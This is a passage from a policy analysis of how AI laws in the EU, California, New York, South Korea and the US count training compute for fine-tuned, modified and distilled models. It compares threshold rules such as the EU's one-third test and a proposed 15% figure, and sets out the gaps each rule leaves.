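The own-use reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words. A company that downloads a file has not "used" the computing power that someone else used to produce it. If training a frontier model were enough, the legislators could have stopped after the words "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model".

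The extra words may have another purpose. When a developer has only just started training, the model hasn't yet taken 10^26 operations, so the law needs to refer to what the developer "intends to use". That explains part of the phrase, but not why the legislators counted the person's computing power rather than the model's.

The second row of the table also supports the own-use reading. It describes someone who fine-tunes a very large open model on one A100 chip for a week. The inherited-compute reading would make this person a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated aim of sparing smaller companies.

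The duties would be fairly light, however. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before the final votes, a developer without large revenues must publish a short transparency report on matters such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These duties are a burden for someone working alone, but they are much lighter than the EU's duties for a systemic-risk provider.

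The inherited-compute reading avoids having a frontier model with no frontier developer. Legislators also presumably wanted the sentence adding the original training run to have some effect. But it has an effect on the own-use reading too, because it stops a developer from counting its own pre-training and later fine-tuning separately. If a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, publishes it and later adds another 8 × 10^25, it has itself used 1.6 × 10^26 and is a frontier developer on both readings.

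The committee's analysis of SB 53 points weakly towards counting only the compute a developer itself uses. It describes the bill's main targets as developers who "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power", and its summary of the definitions omits the sentence about the original training run, though a summary can leave things out for many reasons. The bill's vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, does not resolve the question either. It had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which SB 53 does not include.

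The own-use reading seems better for the definition of a developer, and the full count seems better for the definition of a model. Together they produce an odd result for companies that already qualify as frontier developers. Suppose a large laboratory has trained its own model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and then modifies and releases somebody else's open frontier model. Because it is already a frontier developer, it would apparently owe a transparency report for the modified model, while a start-up that released the same model would owe nothing.

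California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Fixing the wording will therefore take a new statute, unless a court settles its meaning first.

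### New York and South Korea

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally looked at what each developer had spent. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the duties fell on "large developers", which had spent at least $100 million on compute.

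That test would have left out many companies building on open models, however much total compute went into the finished model. At Pistillo and Villalobos's price of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, a company that added 4 × 10^25 FLOP to a base model it downloaded for free would have spent about $40 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The agreement replaced the spending test for developers with a revenue test of $500 million, and the law applies from 1 January 2027. Wherever New York has adopted California's definitions, the same doubt applies about whose computing power counts. The revenue test makes this doubt matter mainly for large companies, because a small firm that fine-tunes an open model would be outside the main duties on either reading.

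South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It requires safety measures for AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold, which a presidential decree set at 10^26 operations. As in the EU, the word "cumulative" and the focus on the system favor counting B. But the statute does not specify whether the total includes compute that another developer used.

The Korean duties fall on "AI business operators", a term that covers both companies that develop AI and companies that use somebody else's AI to offer products or services. Responsibility therefore depends less on who did the training than it does in California. A company could in principle count as the operator of a system above the threshold without having trained anything, so it matters how the authorities would divide the duties between the original developer, a modifier and a company that only offers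 the service.

### Earlier American rules

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, had the same problem before any of these laws applied. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how lawmakers might draft such definitions, reproduces the wording, which contains nothing about models built on existing weights.

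This omission could have made it unclear whether the lower threshold applied to some biological models. Suppose a laboratory took an open language model trained on ordinary text with 2 × 10^23 operations, then used another 1.2 × 10^23 to train it on DNA sequences. If only the laboratory's own training counted, all the data would be biological and the model would exceed the lower threshold. If the base model's training counted too, the total would rise to 3.2 × 10^23, but most of the training would have been on text. The lower threshold would then probably not apply, and the model would be far below the 10^26 threshold.

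Including the base model can also change whether a model meets other parts of the definition, such as what kind of data it was trained on, so it doesn't always make a rule stricter.

The order's compute figures were placeholders. It told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly, and the department could have used that power to specify how to count reused weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

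That same month, the Department of Commerce issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, again using a threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule did not control published weights. If a company downloaded a published model, trained it further and kept the result private, the rule might have controlled the new weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

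### The laws compared

| Law | Threshold | Does B count? | Who is responsible? | What is unclear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes, according to the Commission's non-binding guidelines, even if the base is open | The provider; a modifier normally becomes one if M is more than a third of B | Who is responsible if B + M crosses but M is too small; how to count shared bases, partial reuse and adapters |
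| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | Possibly | The provider, with the same test for modifiers | Whether the base's pre-training counts as updating the new model's parameters |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Yes for the model, on the most natural reading | A frontier developer, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Whether a modifier has "used" the base's compute |
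| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Probably as in California, where the definitions match | Mainly large developers, with revenue above $500 million | Whether a large company's own compute must cross the threshold |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations | Probably, since the total is cumulative | AI business operators, including some that only use others' models | Whether another developer's compute counts, and how operators share the duties |
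| US Executive Order 14110, revoked | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Not specified | Companies developing a covered model or intending to | How to count the base's compute and classify its data |

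## How much added training should make a modifier responsible?

The European Commission holds a modifier responsible when the added training uses more than roughly a third of the compute that went into the base model. A vetoed Californian bill used a fixed amount, and Pistillo and Villalobos have proposed 15%. These thresholds make some sense when the added training resembles the original pre-training. They work badly for reinforcement learning, which has produced large gains in ability with well under a third of the base model's compute. A fractional threshold still exempts the many people who fine-tune models lightly from responsibility, but it needs to be combined with some check on what the modified model can do.

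### The EU test, step by step

The AI Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider, so the European Commission borrowed from EU product law, under which an important change to a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. By analogy, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

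Few modifiers could apply that criterion with confidence, so the Commission gives an indicative threshold. The modifier finds or estimates the compute used to train the base model (B) and estimates the compute used to modify it (M). If M is greater than B/3, the modifier is normally a provider. If the base model already counts as a model with systemic risk, so does the modified one. Otherwise, the modifier has to compare B + M with 10^25 FLOP.

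For the open base of 8 × 10^24 FLOP used in earlier examples, the line is at about 2.7 × 10^24.

Reinforcement learning can make M uncertain, because the Commission's narrow count for ordinary models covers only parameter updates, while its broad count for systemic risk also includes generating private training data. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP on updating the same base and 1.5 × 10^24 on generating the answers that its scoring procedure grades. If generating answers isn't a direct contribution, M is 25% of B on the narrow count and 44% on the broad one. The guidelines don't settle which count the modifier should use for the one-third test when, as here, the base is an ordinary model but the finished model, at 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, is a systemic-risk model.

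### If the modifier doesn't know B

If a modifier cannot know or estimate B, the base model's training compute, a fixed threshold replaces B/3. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the base model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it does not.

These defaults are usually stricter than the test they replace. If the modifier of the 8 × 10^24 base couldn't estimate the base's training compute, the modifier's threshold would fall from 2.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, about 80 times lower. A modifier therefore has good reason to look for the actual figure and gains nothing by choosing a badly documented base.

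Under the two defaults, a company that adds 10^24 FLOP to an undocumented base normally becomes a provider if the base is an ordinary model, but not if the base poses systemic risk. The threshold is a hundred times higher for the riskier base, so the test doesn't measure how dangerous a modification is. The gap is odd but less perverse than it looks, because somebody should already have assessed the riskier base and the duties for modifying an ordinary one are light.

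### Why the Commission chose a fraction

The Commission justifies a relative test with the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Modifying a model usually means training it on more data, and a given amount of data takes more compute on a model with more parameters. A fixed compute limit would therefore make a modifier responsible for a modest change to a large model but not for the same change to a small one.

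If the modifier trains all the parameters of a dense model, P cancels out:

M / B ≈ (6 × P × D_added) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_added / D_original

The one-third test then compares amounts of training data, so the modifier becomes responsible after training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used.

The one-third threshold accounts for differences in model size, but the same amount of new data can make one modifier a provider and not another. One model on the Commission's list has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so a modifier reaches the threshold after training it on 1.1 trillion more. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its modifier needs 12 trillion more. Training each on another 2 trillion tokens would make only the first modifier a provider.

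That may be defensible, since new data probably changes a model less if the model was already trained on a lot of it. But the Commission doesn't make this argument, and the reason it gives supports only the adjustment for the number of parameters.

### What a responsible modifier must do

For an ordinary model, the duties cover only the modification. The modifier must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it used. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the open-source exemptions apply, the modifier has few duties beyond the copyright policy and the data summary.

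If the model has systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the heavier duties that apply to such models. Recital 109 of the Act limits a modifier's obligations to the modification, but the Commission applies that limit only when discussing ordinary duties. It justifies the heavier duties by arguing that the original provider couldn't have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

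*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), a paper on policy options for the EU and UK, suggests a lighter way of meeting such duties. The original developer would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough in a given setting. A modifier might then only have to show that its version stays within the bounds of that argument. This would avoid much duplicated work, but only if the original developer wrote a safety case and shared it with the modifier.

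### What changed between the draft and the final guidelines

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), published in April, proposed a stricter test. It would have made a modifier responsible at a third of the relevant legal threshold, whatever the size of the base model. The draft put the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP, so ordinary duties would have applied from roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP of added training. For modifying a model that already had systemic risk, the figure was roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

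The draft also had a condition for bases below 10^25. It presumed that the modifier was a provider with systemic-risk duties if B + M exceeded 10^25 and the modifier knew B or could reasonably be expected to know it. It set no minimum for M. The Commission explained that nobody would have assessed the systemic risks of such a model before, since the base had been exempt.

The final version's section on modifiers replaces the fixed amounts with a third of B and omits the condition on the sum. The old figures remain only as the basis for the defaults used when B is unknown. The fraction "a third" is the only part of the threshold that stayed the same, although Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, describes the threshold as unchanged.

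The table gives the smallest M that would make a modifier responsible under each version. For bases below 10^25, the last column combines the final one-third test with the Commission's separate instruction to count the compute used to train reused weights.

| Base (B) | Ordinary duties, draft | Ordinary duties, final | Systemic-risk duties, draft | Systemic-risk duties, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
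| 5 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The change was a clear improvement for most modifiers. A threshold of 3 × 10^21 FLOP would have covered about four months' work on a single A100 chip running at full speed. It would have burdened many small projects with little benefit.

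The last row is harder to defend. A laboratory could add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to the largest base and would normally not become a provider, although a model trained from scratch with the same compute would be presumed to have systemic risk. The original developer should at least have assessed that base, whereas nobody has assessed the base in the middle row.

### A fixed amount or 15%

California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning, while the final EU test uses a third of the base model's training compute. For models already over the bill's main threshold of 10^26 operations, the fine-tuning threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. This was 30% of the training compute of a base model that had only just crossed 10^26, close to the EU's third. For a base model trained with 10^27 operations, it would have been 3%, or 3 × 10^25, where the EU test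 would require more than 3.3 × 10^26.

A fixed amount measures the modifier's resources, while a fraction measures how much of the finished model's training the modifier did. The fixed amount is easier to apply, because the modifier needs to know only whether the base model is over the main threshold, not by how much. As base models grow, though, a fixed amount would make modifiers responsible for changes that are smaller and smaller relative to the base, so somebody would have to keep updating it. The bill gave that job to a state agency starting in 2027.

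Pistillo and Villalobos designed their 15% figure for a slightly different purpose, which was to determine whether fine-tuning compute counts towards the main threshold at all. They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from what they call "disguised model retraining", and they set the boundary at the smallest improvement that anyone could reliably detect.

Their derivation starts from results in the *Chinchilla* paper, a 2022 study of how language models improve with compute. Measured prediction error in those results varies by about 1% through chance alone, so an improvement has to be about 2% before one can be 95% confident that it is real. They then apply their scaling law, whose exponent is −0.15. If k is the factor by which compute must grow:

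k^(−0.15) = 0.98

k = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

Lowering error by 2% therefore takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. By the same formula, adding a third more compute, the EU's threshold, lowers error by about 4.2%.

The result depends heavily on the calculation's inputs. With half as much random variation, a 1% improvement would be detectable and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The formula also assumes that more compute can reduce all of the error, but some error always remains because text is partly unpredictable. If that error made up half the total, the reducible half would have to fall by 4% to bring the total down by 2%. This would take about 31% more compute, which is close to the EU's figure.

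The 15% figure is a reasonable estimate of how much more training of the same kind it takes to make a measurable difference. But a measurable improvement isn't necessarily dangerous, so a regulator can't tell from this figure when a modifier has created a new risk.

### How much a little training can add

Both percentages treat a modifier's compute as worth about as much as the original developer's. The evidence on post-training contradicts this.

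Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. The second had extra training in reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

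This was a comparison of finished products, not a controlled experiment. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o, the compute figure is a guess, and o1 also spent longer working on each answer. The whole difference therefore can't be attributed to the added training.

R1-Zero, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a better test because its starting point is known. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to its own open-weight base model. Epoch AI reports that the score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Under the scaling law behind the 15% proposal, a fifth more pre-training would have lowered prediction error by only 2.7%.

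DeepSeek was working on its own model, so the EU's test for modifiers wouldn't apply to it. An outside company that downloaded the base model and did the same training would exceed Pistillo and Villalobos's threshold but fall well below the Commission's.

Other methods need even less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a fine-tuning method, UL2R, that greatly improved performance on some tasks using between 0.1% and 1% of the pre-training compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* draws on a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, who estimated how much extra training compute would have had the same effect as various improvements. Most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and many to increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Some of the other techniques, such as better prompts,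 involved no training, so M would be zero.

These results come mostly from benchmarks in mathematics and other areas where answers are easy to check. They don't show that the same small effort would make a model much better at, say, designing a pathogen. Some of the gain may also come from drawing out abilities that the base model already had. Pistillo and Villalobos cite studies in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing mechanisms. If that happened here, anyone with the open base model could have drawn out the same abilities, and the modifier added less risk than the scores suggest.

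Even with those reservations, a jump from 10% to 71% is a significant change in capabilities in the ordinary sense. Under the Commission's underlying criterion, a modifier who achieved it should probably count as a provider. The one-third figure leads to the opposite conclusion, so a company's lawyers will naturally prefer to use it.

Lowering the figure to 1% would catch more of these cases, but also a huge number of harmless ones. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for accessing and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* warns that if many more companies had to write safety cases, regulators would have less time for each and there might not be enough qualified people to write them.

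A better argument for a high threshold is that original developers can anticipate small modifications. Researchers have shown repeatedly that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident and with harmless data. The developer of an open model knows this and can test for it before release, but it can't test for everything that a well-funded laboratory might do with millions of dollars of further training. On this view, the original developer should be responsible for small changes and the modifier for large ones. The argument works only if the original developer had a duty to assess the risks.

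### When one modifier crosses the threshold

The one-third test can leave a model over the EU's threshold with nobody responsible for it. For example, if an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to an open base model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.15 × 10^25, but the added compute is only 28% of the base model's.

The draft guidelines would have made the modifier responsible if it knew B or should have known it. A one-in-seven rule based on Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% would also make it responsible, since the threshold for this base would be 1.35 × 10^24.

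No fraction above zero closes this gap completely. If a modifier is responsible only when M exceeds a fraction f of B, the gap covers every base between T/(1 + f) and T. It starts at 7.5 × 10^24 when f is one third and at about 8.7 × 10^24 when f is 15%. Setting f to zero closes the gap, but then a small firm takes on every duty if its last week of fine-tuning pushes the total over 10^25.

The gap is more serious for some kinds of training than for others. With a single modifier, the total can't exceed four-thirds of T, and a model trained in the ordinary way with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP is only slightly better than one trained with 10^25. If the 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP was used for reinforcement learning, the model could be much more capable than one trained in the ordinary way with either amount.

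### When several modifiers work in a row

Several modifiers in a row can add much more compute than one can. Suppose an open base model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and four unrelated companies modify it in turn, each adding 30% of the total so far.

| Modifier | Starts from | Adds | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.00 × 10^24 | 1.20 × 10^24 | 5.20 × 10^24 |
| Second | 5.20 × 10^24 | 1.56 × 10^24 | 6.76 × 10^24 |
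| Third | 6.76 × 10^24 | 2.03 × 10^24 | 8.79 × 10^24 |
| Fourth | 8.79 × 10^24 | 2.64 × 10^24 | 1.14 × 10^25 |

The last model has nearly three times the compute of the first and is over the threshold. If each company compares its own M with the model it downloaded, none of them is a provider. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the total has no upper limit. A lower fraction only makes the chain longer. If each modifier adds 14%, it takes seven modifiers to pass 10^25.

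However, the guidelines compare M with the compute of "the original model" but don't define it for a chain of modifications. It could mean the most recent model that has a provider. The first modifier isn't a provider, so the second would then compare its 1.56 × 10^24 with the base model's 4 × 10^24. That is 39%, which makes the second modifier the provider of a new model. The third adds 30% of that model's compute and isn't responsible. The fourth adds 39% of the second modifier's model's compute, so it becomes a provider, and its model is over the threshold.

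This reading fits the text fairly well, since the Commission expects that the original model's provider might be the one to disclose its compute. But it would miss some chains of modifications. If six companies each added 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to the same line of models, the total would reach 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, even though each company had added only 30% of the original model's compute.

The remedy is to add up all the modifications since the last model that had a provider. Pistillo and Villalobos propose something similar, because their 15% applies to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate". In the chain of six, the second company would become responsible, because the training added by then would total 60%. This is a little unfair, since part of that total is another company's training, but the second company chose to build on that model. The harder, practical problem is that it would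 need to know what the first company had done.

### Testing the modified model

A regulator could avoid some of these difficulties by directly measuring the change in the model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to do this.

They prefer to score the original and modified models in each of four broad cognitive domains, then add up the absolute differences. If a modified model gains one point in two domains and loses half a point in a third, the total is 2.5. The modified model would count as new if the total exceeded a limit, which they leave to policymakers.

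They chose a sum because it can handle a series of modifications. Suppose four companies each improve a different domain by one point. The largest change in any single domain is one point, but the sum of the differences from the first model is four. Regulators would still have to compare each version with the first model. If they compared it only with the previous version, every step would measure one point and they would again miss the cumulative change.

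The other method compares the probabilities that the two models give to each answer option on individual test questions. It corrects for the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. This method is better at finding narrow changes. Broad scores might miss a model that had become dangerous in only one subject, such as biology, but a regulator using this method could choose questions from that subject.

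Both methods measure how much a model has changed, not how dangerous it is. A company also changes a model when it makes it worse or removes its knowledge of pathogens. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't try to decide when a modification creates systemic risk. To decide that, a regulator needs to know how capable the modified model is, as well as how much it has changed.

Tests also come late, because a company can't measure the change until it has trained the model, whereas it can work out M from its budget before it starts. Pacchiardi and colleagues are sceptical that anyone will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning will alter a model's behaviour. This is a good reason to keep a compute figure for planning and to use tests before release, when the modifier of an open base can at least run both the original and the modified model itself.

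Another approach is to sort modifications by type. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that treats system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. Substantial modifications would include reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback and deliberate removal of safeguards. This would cover dangerous changes that take too little compute to reach a threshold. But it would also cover a hobbyist who uses human feedback to make a chatbot more polite, and someone would still have to decide when fine-tuning stops being minor.

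### Designation as a backstop

As another check, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

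Designation is harder to apply to modified models because it puts duties on the model's provider, and the modifier in both gap examples normally isn't a provider. The Commission would first have to treat the modification as significant despite the one-third figure, and a modifier that had relied on that figure would have some grounds for complaint.

The Commission also has to learn that the model exists. A company that doesn't consider itself a provider has no reason to notify the Commission, which might not hear of a capable new model until it is published. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* lists registration and documentation among the light duties that a regulator could place on modifiers. The Commission could ask for a short notice from any modifier that knows its model will cross 10^25 FLOP and has added more than a small amount of compute, say 5% of B. The company with the 9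 × 10^24 base would have to send one, and so would the fourth company in the chain. Neither would have to do a full risk assessment unless the Commission looked at its model and decided that one was needed.

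## Should the compute behind teacher models and generated data count?

A developer can reuse a model without copying its weights by training a new model on its output. The compute used to generate that output should count towards the new model's total, and in the EU it usually does. Whether to count the compute used to train the old model is harder to decide. Leaving it out misses one of the least compute-intensive ways to pass ability from one model to another, but adding all of it can push a weak model over the threshold. Regulators should probably leave it out of the new model's total and check instead whether the old model was itself over the threshold.

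### How a teacher passes on ability

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). In one form, the teacher reads a passage and gives a probability for every possible next token, and the student learns to match those probabilities instead of just predicting the token that came next. The probabilities contain more information than the correct token alone because they also show which other tokens were plausible.

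The teacher can also write new text, such as worked solutions to math problems, which the student then trains on like any other text. This is one kind of synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generated. This method needs only the teacher's answers, so it works even with a closed model whose owner sells access.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the compute behind a student into three parts. For large dense models, their formula simplifies to:

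C ≈ 6 × P_student × D_student + 2 × P_teacher × D_student + 6 × P_teacher × D_teacher

As before, P stands for parameters and D for training tokens. The three terms are the compute for training the student, running the teacher on the student's data, and training the teacher. The middle term has a factor of 2 instead of 6 because the teacher's parameters don't change.

Suppose a company trains a 500-billion-parameter teacher model on 10 trillion tokens, then uses it to train a 50-billion-parameter student on 5 trillion tokens.

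| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Running the teacher | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) | 5 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 | 3 × 10^25 |

Running the teacher takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters:

(2 × P_teacher × D_student) / (6 × P_student × D_student) = P_teacher / (3 × P_student)

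Written answers usually take far less compute, because developers use fewer of them. If the same teacher writes 100 billion tokens of solutions and the company keeps the best tenth, writing the solutions takes 10^23 FLOP and training the student on the ones it keeps takes 3 × 10^21. The total is about 1% of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The student might still pick up some of the reasoning ability that the teacher gained from long, compute-intensive reinforcement learning.

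### What the EU counts

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, "including discarded data". In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10. For the written solutions, this raises generation compute from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP.

The 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the table should count too, because the Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The rule matters here because a teacher less clearly "generates data" when it only assigns probabilities to existing text. With that compute included, the student's total is 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still under the threshold.

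The rule on discarded data is hard to separate from the Commission's exclusion for failed experiments in generating synthetic data, which applies when the developer throws away the results. Suppose a developer generates 100 samples, finds them all useless, rewrites its instructions and generates another 100, of which it keeps 10. It can presumably leave out the first 100. In practice, the developer decides whether a bad batch was a failed experiment or part of the filtering, and this could change the compute total a lot if it keeps very few samples.

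The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may look like any other public data. That is a good reason when the developer collected the data from the web, but not when it generated the data itself. The exemption doesn't depend on who made the data, so a company could publish its own generated dataset, train on it, and apparently leave out the compute used to generate it. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting open resources that the developer released recently, for example in the six months before development began. That would deal with most such cases.

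The Commission gives no reason for leaving out the training of teacher models. It may have thought that developers often wouldn't know how much compute was used to train the teacher, or that most teachers exist for other purposes. The exemption is hard to reconcile with recital 111 of the AI Act when a company trains a teacher solely to produce one student, since the purpose of that training is to make the student more capable. A court could therefore take a stricter view than the Commission, although the recital's example is generating synthetic data, not training the model that generates it.

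Lawyers have read the guidelines differently. Technology's Legal Edge tells companies that they must take into account the compute used to create the original model when they distil it. The Commission's annex contradicts this for distillation. The advice makes more sense for quantisation, because a quantised model keeps the original's weights and stores them less precisely.

The confusion may come from another part of the guidelines, where the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It therefore defines "model" broadly, to include everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run. A student distilled from its provider's own teacher might then count as a version of that teacher and share its legal status. But the Commission doesn't say how to treat a student that starts from random weights and trains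 on trillions of tokens, which has arguably had a large pre-training run of its own.

### Adding the teacher's compute, or looking at its status

Casper and colleagues would count the training of a developer's own teacher in full. They call leaving it out the "distillation loophole", and cite the European Commission's draft guidelines as support. But the draft's instructions on cumulative compute covered only the generation of synthetic data, and did not mention distillation or the training of teachers. Under the draft, providers would also count the compute used to generate data that came from other companies' models or purchased datasets, and could make reasonable estimates when they didn't know how many outputs the seller had discarded.

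The final guidelines rejected Casper and colleagues' position by expressly excluding the compute used to train the teacher. They also exempted the compute used to generate public synthetic data, but confirmed that the compute used to generate discarded samples counts. They dropped the specific permission to estimate the compute behind other companies' data, leaving only the general 30% margin of error.

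Before the Commission published either version, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed two other remedies. One would cover every student model whose teacher is over the threshold, however little compute was used to train the student. The other would lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves, which they estimated at up to about tenfold. In the EU, the threshold for such models would fall to 10^24 FLOP.

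| Rule | What it compares in the example | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.5 × 10^24 with 10^25 | No |
| Final EU guidelines | 6.5 × 10^24 with 10^25 | No |
| Casper and colleagues | 3.65 × 10^25 with 10^25 | Yes |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, teacher's status | The teacher's 3 × 10^25 with 10^25 | Yes |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, lower threshold | At least 1.5 × 10^24 with 10^24 | Yes |

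Adding up all the compute correctly measures how much the developer used, but it can overstate what the student model can do. Suppose a weaker teacher has 133 billion parameters and took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Running it on the student's data takes another 1.3 × 10^24 and training the student takes 1.5 × 10^24, so the student's total is about 1.08 × 10^25. The student is now over the threshold and its teacher isn't, although the student is much smaller and probably no more capable.

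A rule based on the teacher's status avoids this result because it doesn't cover the weaker teacher's student model. But the rule has no minimum. It would cover a university student who trains a tiny model on a few thousand answers from a leading chatbot, as well as a company that distils a serious competitor to that chatbot.

### New York's deleted clause

New York briefly had a rule that covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The rule was in the RAISE Act as first signed, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The act defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

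At Pistillo and Villalobos's rough price for compute, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A threshold that high would have exempted university students and small firms, but also almost anyone who fine-tuned a model on written answers. Another gap was that the definition excluded any student model as large as its teacher, however much it learned.

The clause never took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that removed it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now defines a frontier model by its training compute alone, in almost the same words as California's law. The definition mentions neither teachers nor synthetic data, so a student trained from scratch with less than 10^26 operations appears to fall outside it, however capable its teacher was.

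The amended law gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, including rules on further reporting. That office might be able to ask frontier developers about their distilled models, though it presumably couldn't use a reporting rule to change the law's definition of a frontier model.

### How much compute distillation saves

The tenfold figure comes mostly from older models. Pistillo and Villalobos cite TinyBERT, which was 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the 2018 language model it learned from, and DistilBERT, which was 40% smaller. They also cite Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. In reinforcement learning, agents taught by expert agents needed almost ten times fewer steps to match agents trained from scratch.

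A threshold should be based on comparing a distilled model with an equally good model trained without a teacher, which most of these comparisons don't do. If a student is ten times smaller than its teacher but also noticeably worse, some of the apparent saving is just lost quality. Pistillo and Villalobos give one comparison at equal quality, from experiments published in 2023, in which the best distilled models needed 60% less compute. That 2.5-fold saving would justify a threshold of 4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^24.

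Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, ran a more systematic study. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's error from its size, its training data and its teacher's error. They then compared distillation with ordinary training under different assumptions about which parts of the teacher's compute to count.

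If the teacher already exists, distillation can produce a better student than ordinary training does with the same compute. With enough compute, ordinary training always matches distillation, but larger students need more compute to reach that point. If the teacher's training is counted and there is only one student, ordinary training always produces a better model for the same total compute. In that case, distillation mostly shifts compute from training the student to training the teacher.

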